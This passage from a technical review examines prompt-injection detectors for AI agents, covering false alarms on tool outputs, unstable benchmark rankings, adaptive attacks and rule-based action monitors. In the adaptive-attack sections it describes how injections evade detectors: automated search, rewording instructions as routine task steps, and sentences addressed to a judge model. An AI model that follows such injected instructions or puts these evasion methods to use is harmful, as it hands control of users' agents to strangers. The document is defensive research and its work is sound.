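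The usual summary figure, AUROC, can hide this weakness because it gives equal weight to every harmless text. Suppose a detector scores 1 per cent of harmless texts above every attack and the other 99 per cent below every attack. Its AUROC is 0.99 out of a possible 1, but it catches no attacks at any false-positive rate below 1 per cent.

Real detectors show milder versions of the same problem. Jacob and colleagues trained two models of similar size on the same data, and their AUROCs were 0.976 and 0.971. At 1 per cent false positives, the model with the higher AUROC caught 43 per cent of injections and the other caught 71 per cent. When Liu gave Sheltron the user's request, its AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but the share of AgentDojo injections it caught at 1 per cent false positives fell by more than half.

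Jacob and colleagues also built their own detector from a language model with 8 billion parameters. It caught 94.8 per cent of injections at 1 per cent false positives, 65.3 per cent at 0.1 per cent and 47.5 per cent at 0.05 per cent. No earlier detector in their comparison caught more than 21 per cent at any of these settings. Even so, at the strictest setting the new detector missed more than half of the injections, and if one text in 10,000 carried an injection, fewer than one alarm in ten would be real.

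Those results are also somewhat inflated. The training and test data come from different collections, but many of the attacks in both follow the same four templates with different linking phrases. Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds on the test data, as Liu later did, and acknowledge that they should have used separate data. They excluded tool calls from the study.

### Fifteen detectors on harmless tool outputs

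Liu measured false alarms using tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. AgentDojo and τ-bench both supply the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, so Liu ran those calls directly, with no language model and no attack, and recorded what the tools returned. This gave 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks. Liu then ran fifteen detectors at their default thresholds on these outputs and counted a task as blocked if a detector flagged any of its outputs. This count is slightly pessimistic, since an agent may sometimes complete the task without an output that the software has dropped.

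The table compares the share of AgentDojo tasks that each detector blocked with the share the formula predicts for a task with the average number of outputs (339/97, or about 3.5).

| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, predicted | Tasks blocked, measured | τ-bench outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 73.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% |
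| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% | 66.9% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 12.1% | 36.3% | 34.0% | 1.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 32.4% | 28.9% | 4.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 20.9% | 17.5% | 46.2% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 11.7% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| TestSavant | 3.2% | 10.7% | 10.3% | 1.8% |
| Sentinel v2 | 2.1% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 0.5% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
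| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The false-alarm rates range from zero to more than 90 per cent. With no attacker present, ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard would each have stopped more than half of the AgentDojo tasks. Liu left out two other detectors, which flagged every passage of ordinary software documentation in a preliminary test.

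The formula agrees closely with the measurements when false alarms are rare. It overestimates blocked tasks for some of the detectors that flag many outputs, most clearly PIGuard and Prompt Guard 1, partly because tasks differ in length. A long task can have several false alarms but counts as only one blocked task, so a calculation based on the average length is too high. But this affects every detector that flags about 30 per cent of outputs in much the same way, so it doesn't explain why PIGuard fell eleven points short of its prediction and ProtectAI v2 only two.

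The rest of PIGuard's gap comes from clustering. Its 100 false alarms fell in 58 tasks, whereas ProtectAI v2's 102 fell in 67. Outputs from the same task often share a format, so a detector that flags one tends to flag the others. At a given false-positive rate, more clustering means that fewer tasks have false alarms, but those tasks have more of them.

Detectors that flagged more harmless outputs on AgentDojo usually flagged more on τ-bench too, although the two benchmarks differ in subject and format. Liu found a Kendall rank correlation of 0.67 between the detectors' false-alarm rankings on the two benchmarks, where 1 means the rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Prismor and Prompt Guard 1 were clear exceptions.

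A detector's false alarm rate on ordinary prose was a poor guide to its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of educational web pages and 1.2 per cent of business emails, but 30.1 per cent of AgentDojo outputs. Qualifire Sentinel flagged 18.2 per cent of a mixture of documentation, emails and web pages, but almost no tool outputs. A developer who tests detectors only on prose could easily choose the wrong one for an agent.

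### Trigger words, markup and length

Li and Liu built NotInject to test for false alarms caused by trigger words. They compared how often each word appears in attacks and in harmless texts, and kept the words that rank much higher in attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed words with no real connection to injections. Finally, a model wrote ordinary sentences using the remaining words, 113 with one of the words, 113 with two and 113 with three.

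Prompt Guard 1 classified fewer than 1 per cent of these sentences correctly, and ProtectAI v2 classified 57 per cent correctly. Llama Guard 3, a general safety model from Meta, got 99.7 per cent right but caught only 28 per cent of the attacks in Li and Liu's other tests. A detector can avoid false alarms by flagging very little, so a NotInject score means little without a detection rate.

Li and Liu's experiments show that training a detector to catch more attacks can also make it raise more false alarms. When they added injections in new formats to PIGuard's training data, its accuracy on attacks rose from 70 to 76 per cent, but its accuracy on NotInject fell from 75 to 64 per cent. Retraining it from scratch with their 1,000 extra harmless texts raised accuracy on NotInject to 87 per cent and slightly improved accuracy on attacks.

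Trigger words affect newer models less, but to varying degrees. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite, a general safety classifier, flagged 1.8 per cent of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6 per cent of those with three. For Qwen3Guard, the rate rose from zero to 3.5 per cent. LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces, flagged none of the sentences.

A detector can score well on NotInject and still raise many false alarms in an agent. PIGuard classifies 87 per cent of NotInject's sentences correctly, yet it flagged 29.5 per cent of the harmless AgentDojo outputs, which Liu reports contained no instructions. The format of the outputs seems to be a larger cause of these false alarms. AgentDojo presents tool outputs in YAML, which puts a field name before each value. When Liu removed the field names, PIGuard's false-positive rate on one set of outputs fell from 20.0 to 6.7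 per cent, and it still caught about as many injections. Removing tables, badges and links from software documentation lowered its false-positive rate on that text from 24.6 to 5.6 per cent.

Removing the field names is an easy improvement for a developer who intends to keep the default threshold, but it helps much less when the developer needs very few false alarms. With the names removed and the threshold set for 1 per cent false positives, PIGuard caught 3.0 per cent of AgentDojo injections and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2 per cent, evidently because some harmless outputs still scored higher than most attacks.

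Long texts also cause problems for other detector designs. *PIShield* (2025) reports extremely high false-positive rates for DataSentinel and Attention Tracker on two collections of long texts. DataSentinel had raised almost no false alarms in its developers' tests, which used short language tasks. AgentDojo's outputs are mostly short synthetic records, so a detector that does well on them could still fail when an agent reads whole reports.

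### Why the rankings change from one benchmark to the next

To measure detection, Liu labelled outputs as injected or harmless by comparing runs with and without the attack. Liu had first searched each output for the attack text, but AgentDojo adds line breaks to long text when it formats an output. As a result, the search labelled every output containing one particular attack as harmless.

The table gives the share of injections each detector caught when its threshold was set to give 1 per cent false positives on the same benchmark. It includes the two task-aware judges.

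| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Qwen judge | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |
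| TestSavant | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% |
| JasperLS | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| Sentinel v2 | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 7.6% | 30.1% | 1.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard ranks first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and near the bottom on AgentDojo. The rank correlation between those two benchmarks is 0.01, so a detector's rank on one doesn't help predict its rank on the other. Even between the two agent benchmarks, the correlation is only 0.28, which could be chance with so few detectors. Akinrele and Gowda found the same instability in a different set of tests. Transformer encoders led in most of them, but a simple model based only on words did about as well on a set of difficult injections.

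At its default threshold, PIGuard catches 73 per cent of AgentDojo injections, but it also flags 20 per cent of the harmless outputs in that test. Some of these, like the "Password updated" confirmation, get scores close to the maximum. A threshold high enough to let them pass also lets almost every attack through, which explains PIGuard's 2.1 per cent result. On BIPIA, PIGuard catches 93 per cent of attacks at the default threshold and flags only 0.2 per cent of harmless texts.

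The AgentDojo column is less precise than its 585 harmless outputs suggest, because they appear to be 195 outputs counted three times. Liu planted three attacks in turn and each time kept the outputs that the attack left unchanged as harmless examples. A threshold that flags 1 per cent of harmless outputs therefore depends on the two that score highest. This may explain the Llama judge's wide 95 per cent interval, which runs from 27 to 75 per cent around a result of 55.3 per cent.

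Those 195 outputs are also the easier ones, such as confirmations, which no attacker could write to. They exclude the clean versions of outputs that contain other people's text. Liu's figures for all 339 clean outputs imply that PIGuard and ProtectAI v2 each flagged more than 40 per cent of the excluded ones. In a real deployment, such a detector would need a higher threshold and would catch even fewer injections.

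#### What the training data had in common with the tests

The detectors' training data helps explain these results. Li and Liu published PIGuard's training data, and Liu searched it for copies of benchmark texts. It contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which are emails, tables and coding answers with and without attacks. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and PIGuard's data follows the rules by including none from the test half. But both halves come from the same source, and BIPIA inserts them into the same kinds of document. When Liu restricted the test to attacks from the test half, PIGuard's detection rate fell only from 97.9 to 95.1 per cent.

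PIGuard's training data also includes 53 of the 62 attacker instructions from InjecAgent, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. Liu planted all 62 in τ-bench product names. PIGuard caught 52.1 per cent of the outputs containing an instruction from its training data and 55.8 per cent of those containing one of the other nine, so training on an attack's wording gave it no advantage when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

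Horizon-Labs, by contrast, led on both agent benchmarks. Liu searched its five relevant training datasets and found no text from any of the benchmarks, but those datasets consist of documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs similar in form to its training inputs.

The evidence is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't prove it. Only these two detectors have training data open enough to examine, and a search for exact copies misses paraphrases. Horizon-Labs is also newer than most of the others and reads four times as much text at once as PIGuard. Prompt Guard 2 fits the conclusion less well, because it caught more than half of the injections on both agent benchmarks with almost no false alarms, though Meta does not mention training it on agent data.

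A published benchmark score can mislead a buyer. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a 2025 comparison by Mozilla.ai, tested guardrail models on BIPIA emails and tables and judged PIGuard effective against indirect injection. PIGuard caught 96 per cent of the attacks in emails, but the harmless examples were prompts from another dataset, so a detector could tell many of them from attacks just by noticing which texts were emails.

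Even with that advantage, the reported figures imply that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts. Its precision, the share of alarms that were real, was 79 per cent in the comparison, but half of the test texts were attacks. If one text in 10,000 were an attack, the same error rates would mean that about one alarm in 2,700 was real.

### Holding out whole datasets

Liu had to use released detectors as they were. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained new ones and so could control exactly what they learned from. These detectors are simple classifiers that take a language model's activations as input. The data are 105,000 texts from 18 datasets, covering injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and harmless material.

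Researchers usually test such a classifier by mixing all the datasets, training on four fifths of the texts and testing on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every text has been tested. Because the datasets are mixed, the test texts come from the same sources as the training texts. Fomin compared this with the stricter procedure of training on all datasets except one and testing on the one left out.

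With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 on the usual test and 0.912 on the stricter one. The chance of a harmless text scoring higher than an attack therefore rose about twentyfold, from 0.4 to 8.8 per cent. On three other models, the AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Error rates on some datasets were much higher than the averages. One dataset consists of harmless emails from the energy company Enron. A classifier trained partly on other Enron emails flagged 0.8 per cent of them, and one trained without any Enron emails flagged 17.4 per cent, though the two figures come from different samples. The first figure would have been a badly misleading estimate of the false alarm rate for an agent that reads business mail. Detection rates were just as unpredictable. When InjecAgent was held out of training, the classifier built on Llama caught 98.9 per cent of the attacks in that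 dataset, and the one built on a small Qwen model caught none.

A likely reason for the gap is that the classifiers learn to recognise where a text comes from. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless texts, so knowing the source is often enough to label a text correctly. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the source from the same activations, and it was right 89 per cent of the time. But the gap also appears in datasets that mix the two kinds of text, and removing the most suspicious features barely changed the result, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight in training, did not close it.

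Fomin also ran several released detectors on the whole collection. At their default settings, they differed greatly on indirect injections:

| Detector | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Deepset v2 | over 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Activation classifier, source held out | 66.7% | 6.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 8.0% | 4.2% |

None of these detectors would be enough on its own. Among those with a tolerable false-positive rate, the activation classifier caught the most attacks, but at 6.8 per cent it would interrupt about three quarters of tasks that read twenty harmless outputs. Prompt Guard 2 would interrupt about 8 per cent of those tasks but miss most of the attacks.

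### Attacks that nearly every detector missed

Detection also depends on what the attacker wants. Every AgentDojo attack is meant to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. BIPIA's attacks have a wider range of goals, and Liu broke the results down by type, again at a 1 per cent false positive rate.

The attacks that were hardest to detect asked the model to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard, with its BIPIA training, caught 93 per cent of them. Prompt Guard 1 caught 39 per cent, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20 per cent. Such an attack does less damage than a stolen payment, but it still lets a stranger control the agent. It is hard to recognise from the text alone because a harmless request in an email looks like any other request between two people.

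The detectors also differ in which attacks they miss. Sheltron caught 87 per cent of the attacks that change how the model answers the user's question, but only 16 per cent of one group of attacks planted in code. The Qwen judge showed nearly the opposite pattern. Running both might catch attacks with a wider range of goals, but it would also combine their false alarms.

The judges' blind spots may come partly from the question in their prompt, which Liu did not vary. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four different prompts and tested each on the same 10,054 texts:

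| Prompt | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentions indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Casts the model as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The model was the same throughout, so the prompt's wording alone moved detection from 11 to 93 per cent. Mentioning indirect injection reduced both missed attacks and false alarms. The security-analyst prompt caught the most attacks, but it also flagged 91 per cent of the harmless emails from BIPIA, which would block an agent from reading most of its user's mail. Because rewording a judge's prompt in effect creates a new detector, a developer who does so has to measure its false alarms again.

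## How detectors fare when the attacker adapts

Suppose a detector catches 95 of 100 static attacks. An attacker who finds out which five got through will send only those, and the detection rate will fall to zero. The attacker can also write new texts and keep any that work. A detection rate measured on static attacks is therefore an upper bound on the rate against an adaptive attacker. How far the real rate falls below it depends on what the attacker knows, what feedback they get and how often they can try.

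### Four detectors under automated search

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90 per cent for most of the twelve. Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the design of the defence and has ample computing power, following a convention in cryptography that dates from 1883. They tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take.

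Four of the twelve were injection detectors: Prompt Guard 2, ProtectAI v2, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The automated attack was a search in which a language model proposed injections, tried them on the protected agent and revised the promising ones. It saw the detector's score and verdict as well as the agent's output, and it had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo cases. These are the results for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

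| Detector | Static attack success | Search attack success | Median attempts needed | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The median covers only the cases where the search succeeded. PIGuard held up best, but it did not give the complete protection its static result had suggested. With three other models running the agent, the search succeeded in 49 to 64 per cent of cases against PIGuard, compared with 75 to 100 per cent with no defence. PIGuard also reduced the number of ordinary tasks the Gemini agent completed from 72 of 97 to 38.

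Nasr and colleagues state that the detectors have higher false-positive rates than the other defences, but the table they cite reports utility, not false-positive rates. Utility measures false positives only indirectly, since an agent can also fail a task for reasons unrelated to the detector. The utility figures are consistent with Liu's direct count of blocked tasks, in which Prompt Guard 2 blocked few legitimate tasks, while ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard blocked many.

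Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls but did not know whether a defence was in place. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of the 29 scenarios that both it and the participants attempted, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75 per cent, so the participants' perfect collective score depended heavily on the number of people trying.

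DataSentinel, which checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key, also failed, even though its developers had trained it against a simulated attacker. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacking model, giving it a description of the method and a score for how likely the detection model was to repeat the key. The attacking model evaded DataSentinel in every case by redefining the user's task instead of giving a competing order.

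### Injections that read like part of the task

Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's action as a routine step in the user's task, such as making a record that company policy required. The wording was not hostile, and genuine documents contain similar steps. In the invoice example, a notice of new bank details could come from a fraudster or a supplier that has changed banks. To catch the fraud, a detector that sees only the text would have to flag both. Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors cannot catch such injections without flagging many more harmless texts.

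*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trade-off. DataFilter is a language model that deletes suspected injections from a text and passes on the rest. An early version, which did not receive the user's request, stopped every static attack tested on AgentDojo, but it did so by deleting anything that looked like an instruction, including many harmless ones.

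Detectors can also miss an injection because they respond mainly to alarming words. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) placed harmless-sounding instructions inside 600 characters of other text. ProtectAI v2's scores averaged 0.600 when that text was meaningless filler and 0.007 when it was a coherent document. Prompt Guard 2 scored the instructions near zero in both settings. An attacker who writes a plausible document therefore has an advantage even without knowing anything about the detector.

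### Rewriting attacks to lower their score

Biswas then tested how much simple automatic rewriting helps an attacker who can see a detector's scores but not its internal calculations. For each of 91 injections based on BIPIA, a language model wrote four versions that kept the instruction but sounded like ordinary document text. Biswas selected the version with the lowest score. Rewriting raised Prompt Guard 2's miss rate from 59 to 99 per cent and ProtectAI v2's from 65 to 87 per cent.

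Biswas also ran the injections on a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, to see whether they still worked. The percentages in the study correspond to these counts out of 91:

| | Prompt Guard 2 | ProtectAI v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Originals missed | 54 | 59 |
| Rewrites missed | 90 | 79 |
| Originals that worked on the model | 35 | 35 |
| Rewrites that worked on the model | 14 | 18 |
| Rewrites missed that also worked | 14 | 15 |

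The softer wording that got past the detectors also made the model less likely to obey. About one rewrite in six both evaded the detector and worked, which is no better than the attacker could have done without rewriting. In the larger set of 210 injections from which the 91 came, 23 per cent of the originals evaded Prompt Guard 2 and worked on the same model, and 29 per cent evaded ProtectAI v2 and worked. The rise in the miss rate therefore overstates the attacker's gain. A sensible attacker would keep the originals that already worked and rewrite only the others, but Biswas does not report how many extra successes that would bring. Four rewrites per attack is also little effort compared with the 800 attempts in Nasr and colleagues' search.

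Judges built from language models may also follow instructions in the text they are supposed to assess. When Biswas added a sentence addressed to the classifier to each of about 210 injections, the miss rate of a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 71 to 81 per cent. The same sentence lowered the encoders' miss rates, from 56 to 4 per cent for Prompt Guard 2 and from 68 to 19 per cent for ProtectAI v2. An attack tailored to one kind of detector can therefore be easier for another kind to catch.

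*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) includes a small test, added in its July revision, of an attacker who knows how a detector works. One of the paper's detectors compares a text with known attack phrases, using a public table of synonyms to recognise variations. It caught 19 of 20 ordinary attacks but none of 20 reworded by someone who had read the table. The attacker did not need to see the detector's scores or make repeated attempts. Munirathinam did not check whether the reworded attacks still worked on a model, and the result applies only to this detector and one type of attack.

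### Attacks collected from live websites

Researchers invent most of the injections in benchmarks. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead takes 32,187 injections from webpages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026, and adds 6,488 from an earlier benchmark. It leaves each injection unchanged, rewrites the surrounding page to protect privacy, and pairs that page with a clean copy. The two versions share a topic and layout, so a detector cannot use those features to tell them apart.

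They trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on 29,500 of these pairs and tested it on the other 9,175. They also prompted general-purpose models to act as detectors. The table shows results for pages converted to Markdown, a plain-text format. The detection rates are approximate, calculated from the accuracy, F1 scores and false-positive rates that Chen and colleagues report.

| Detector | Attacked pages flagged | Clean pages flagged |
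|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21.2% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 94% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 3.8% |

On the original HTML, BrowseSafe-Guard did better, catching about 98 per cent of attacked pages and flagging 1.4 per cent of clean ones. These static detection rates probably overstate how well the detectors would do on the live web. The collection started from pages that a classifier or a keyword search had picked out. Three models then voted twice on each page, and Chen and colleagues kept it only if at least four of the six votes identified an injection, so injections that models tend to overlook would rarely have been included. This selection particularly favours GPT-5.5, which was one of the voters.

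Recognising an injection did not reliably stop a model from following it. Chen and colleagues had fifteen models classify pages and, separately, carry out tasks on them. In 74 per cent of cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged the page when asked to classify it.

The adaptive test, BrowseSafe-Adapt, used an attacking model that started with the original injection and revised it after each failure, up to 64 attempts in all. The model received an analysis of the agent's behaviour and a list of the unmet parts of the attacker's goal. Chen and colleagues first ran the test on 1,024 tasks against seven agents with no separate detector. The original injections succeeded in 0.5 to 4 per cent of tasks. After revision, the attack success rate was 31 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5, 65 per cent against GPT-5.5 and between 79 and 95 per cent against the other five.

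Attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded more often than attacks that had to make it take an action, such as altering a file or sending a message. The rates were 41 versus 8 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5, and 81 versus 29 per cent against GPT-5.5.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the test on one of the seven agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with BrowseSafe-Guard screening each page. When the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice that the page was blocked and continued its task.

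| | No detector | BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, first attempt | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attack success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Average attempts used | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The average counts a failed attack as 64 attempts. The detector cut the attack success rate by two thirds on the first attempt, by about a quarter within eight attempts and by a tenth within 64. Most of the attacker's gain from further attempts came from revising the text, not from repetition alone. If each of eight attempts had the same 1.4 per cent chance as the first, at most about 10 per cent of attacks would succeed (1 − 0.986⁸), but 60 per cent did. Of the 862 attacks that eventually succeeded, 848 did so on pages that the detector had passed. The other 14 succeeded on pages it had blocked, in some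 cases because the attacker only wanted to disrupt the task.

### When the attacker sees less

A real attacker may not see a detector's scores. Hiding the scores offers little protection if anyone can download the detector, as with Prompt Guard 2, ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard, because the attacker can run a copy and read its scores. It could offer more protection for a private detector.

Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON both with and without knowledge of its design. MELON is a defence that runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if both runs produce the same tool call. Against an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B, their search succeeded in 95 per cent of cases with full knowledge of MELON and still succeeded in 76 per cent without any knowledge of it.

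*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft challenge in which 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to get a simulated email assistant to send an unauthorised message. The participants knew which defences were in use but could not see the model's replies. After each attempt, they learned which stages had succeeded, such as whether the email had got past the defence. Failed attempts carried no penalty.

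About 29,000 distinct emails triggered the unauthorised tool call, and about 3,000 of those also evaded the defences. The text classifiers caught 60 to 68 per cent of attacks. A language-model judge caught 99.4 per cent, and attackers needed five to six times as many attempts to beat it. Attacks that the defences caught had triggered the tool more often than the attacks they missed. This matches Biswas's finding that evading a detector tends to weaken an attack.

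Even with a miss rate of 0.6 per cent, a persistent attacker could get past the judge. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one email getting through in 100 attempts would be 45 per cent, although that email would still have to persuade the agent. Abdelnabi and colleagues had set the classifiers to keep false positives below 5 per cent on their own test data, which is a high limit for an agent that reads many outputs per task.

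Defenders can adapt too. For a second phase, the organisers updated their detectors and blocked close variants of earlier attacks. Fewer attacks succeeded, but the second phase also had only a quarter as many submissions and a different set of challenges, so the effect of the updates is uncertain.

### Limiting the number of attempts

Limiting the number of attempts can help a great deal if an attacker has to experiment on the live agent. BrowseSafe-Guard was most useful on the first attempt, and the searches by Nasr and colleagues typically needed dozens of attempts to beat a detector. Each failed attempt may also alert the defender and lead them to block the sender.

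Munirathinam built a simple version of such a limit. It records texts that score just below the detection threshold and lowers the threshold for any source that produces too many of them. In one test, with the threshold starting at 0.7, the detector let through ten texts from one source that each scored 0.65. It then blocked an eleventh that scored 0.63, but still let through a text with that score from another source. The test shows that the mechanism works as designed, but Munirathinam did not test it against an attacker who spreads attempts over several accounts.

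A limit on attempts also does not cover those made elsewhere. An attacker can rehearse against a copy of the detector and a similar agent, then send only the finished attack to the real target. Attacks carry over between models to some extent. Participants in the LLMail-Inject challenge wrote their emails against Phi-3 and GPT-4o mini. When Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed attacks from the challenge on other models, the attacks succeeded 47 per cent of the time against GPT-5 mini and 32 per cent against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injections. In earlier benchmarks, attacks on SecAlign had succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time.

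### DataFilter under two kinds of adaptive attack

The finished version of DataFilter receives the user's request along with the tool output, so it can keep instructions relevant to the task. With GPT-4o running the agent, DataFilter held the success rate of four static AgentDojo attacks to 1.2 per cent or less, and utility fell only from 81.4 to 79.4 per cent.

Wang and colleagues then wrote adaptive attacks by hand, including some that addressed DataFilter directly and tried to make it let the injection through as clean data. On AgentDojo, these attacks succeeded in 15.7 per cent of cases without the filter and in none with it. On SEP, a collection of general language tasks with injected instructions, DataFilter cut their success rate from 72.2 to 1.0 per cent with GPT-4o and from 77.6 to 0.3 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B.

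The automated search that Nasr and colleagues had used was far more effective. It succeeded in 83 per cent of AgentDojo cases against DataFilter, compared with 100 per cent with no defence and between 93 and 99 per cent against four other defences. With DataFilter, utility without an attack was 76 per cent, slightly higher than with no defence. Wang and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an attacker to know this much about the system, but useful as a worst case.

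The gap between no successful attacks and 83 per cent on the same benchmark shows that a developer's own adaptive attacks may reveal little. DataFilter had the lowest attack success rate in the comparison, which left out PIGuard. The figures for the undefended agent and three of the other defences match those of Nasr and colleagues for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the search succeeded against PIGuard 71 per cent of the time. PIGuard let fewer attacks succeed than DataFilter, but the agent completed about twice as many ordinary tasks with DataFilter.

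Some of the injections that beat DataFilter were written to look like a necessary step in the task. Although the filter had access to the user's request, it could not reliably tell whether the request called for that step.

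## How declared rules are checked before an action runs

An attacker can reword an injection until it gets past a detector, but still needs the agent to take the same action. In the invoice case, the agent still has to propose a payment to the attacker's account. A declared rule checks that proposed payment regardless of the text that led to it.

### The reference monitor

The idea of checking actions against declared rules before they run comes from shared computers. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same machine, but any of them might write a program to read files they had no right to see. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), Anderson recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's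 user may do.

Anderson required that the monitor be safe from tampering by any program, run on every attempted access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, did not meet the second requirement. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but that check stopped whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. Treating the operating system as the monitor would have failed the third requirement, because nobody could fully test its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

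In an AI agent, the language model takes the place of the untrusted program, and the monitor is ordinary software that sits between the model's proposed call and the tool. To meet the first requirement, the agent must have no tool that can edit the policy or the monitor's records. This is a risk with coding agents, which can often write to most files on a computer. The second requirement takes deliberate work because, according to Microsoft, the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has no built-in point at which software checks a call against a policy. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit adds one. Fixed rules meet the third requirement better than a language model does, since nobody can test a model on every possible input.

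### A function with three outcomes

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, their software for running agents, write the check as a function:

D(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, ask or deny

Each rule in Agentao has an outcome and three tests, one each for the tool's name, the arguments and the state. The rule matches a call only if all three tests succeed. The tool and arguments come from the proposed call, and the state covers whatever else the rules refer to, such as the agent's current mode or the payments it has already made. The outcome "ask" holds the call until a person confirms it.

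The software must first check that the call is well formed. Agentao refuses malformed calls and calls to unknown tools. Argument types matter because a limit of 5,000 is meaningless if the amount can be arbitrary text. A negative number would also satisfy that limit. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) checks each individual value inside nested arguments and rejects any that the tool's registration does not permit. If an email tool accepts a list of recipients, every recipient needs to be checked, because one outsider is enough to leak the message.

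### A policy for the invoice

Suppose the invoice asks for 1,200 and the user's company keeps a list of its suppliers' accounts that the agent cannot edit. A short policy for the task could have five rules:

1. Allow the agent to read files in the invoice folder.
2. Allow a payment of more than zero and up to 5,000 to an account on the list.
3. Ask the user about a payment of more than 5,000 to an account on the list.
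4. Deny any payment if the agent has already made one during this task.
5. Deny any call that matches none of the rules above.

When several rules match, deny takes precedence over ask, and ask over allow. The policy then gives these decisions:

| Proposed call | Matching rules | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | 1 | Allow |
| Pay 1,200 to the supplier | 2 | Allow |
| Pay 1,200 to the attacker's account | 5 | Deny |
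| Pay 12,000 to the supplier | 3 | Ask |
| Pay a second bill of 800 to a listed supplier | 2 and 4 | Deny |
| Add an account to the list | 5 | Deny |

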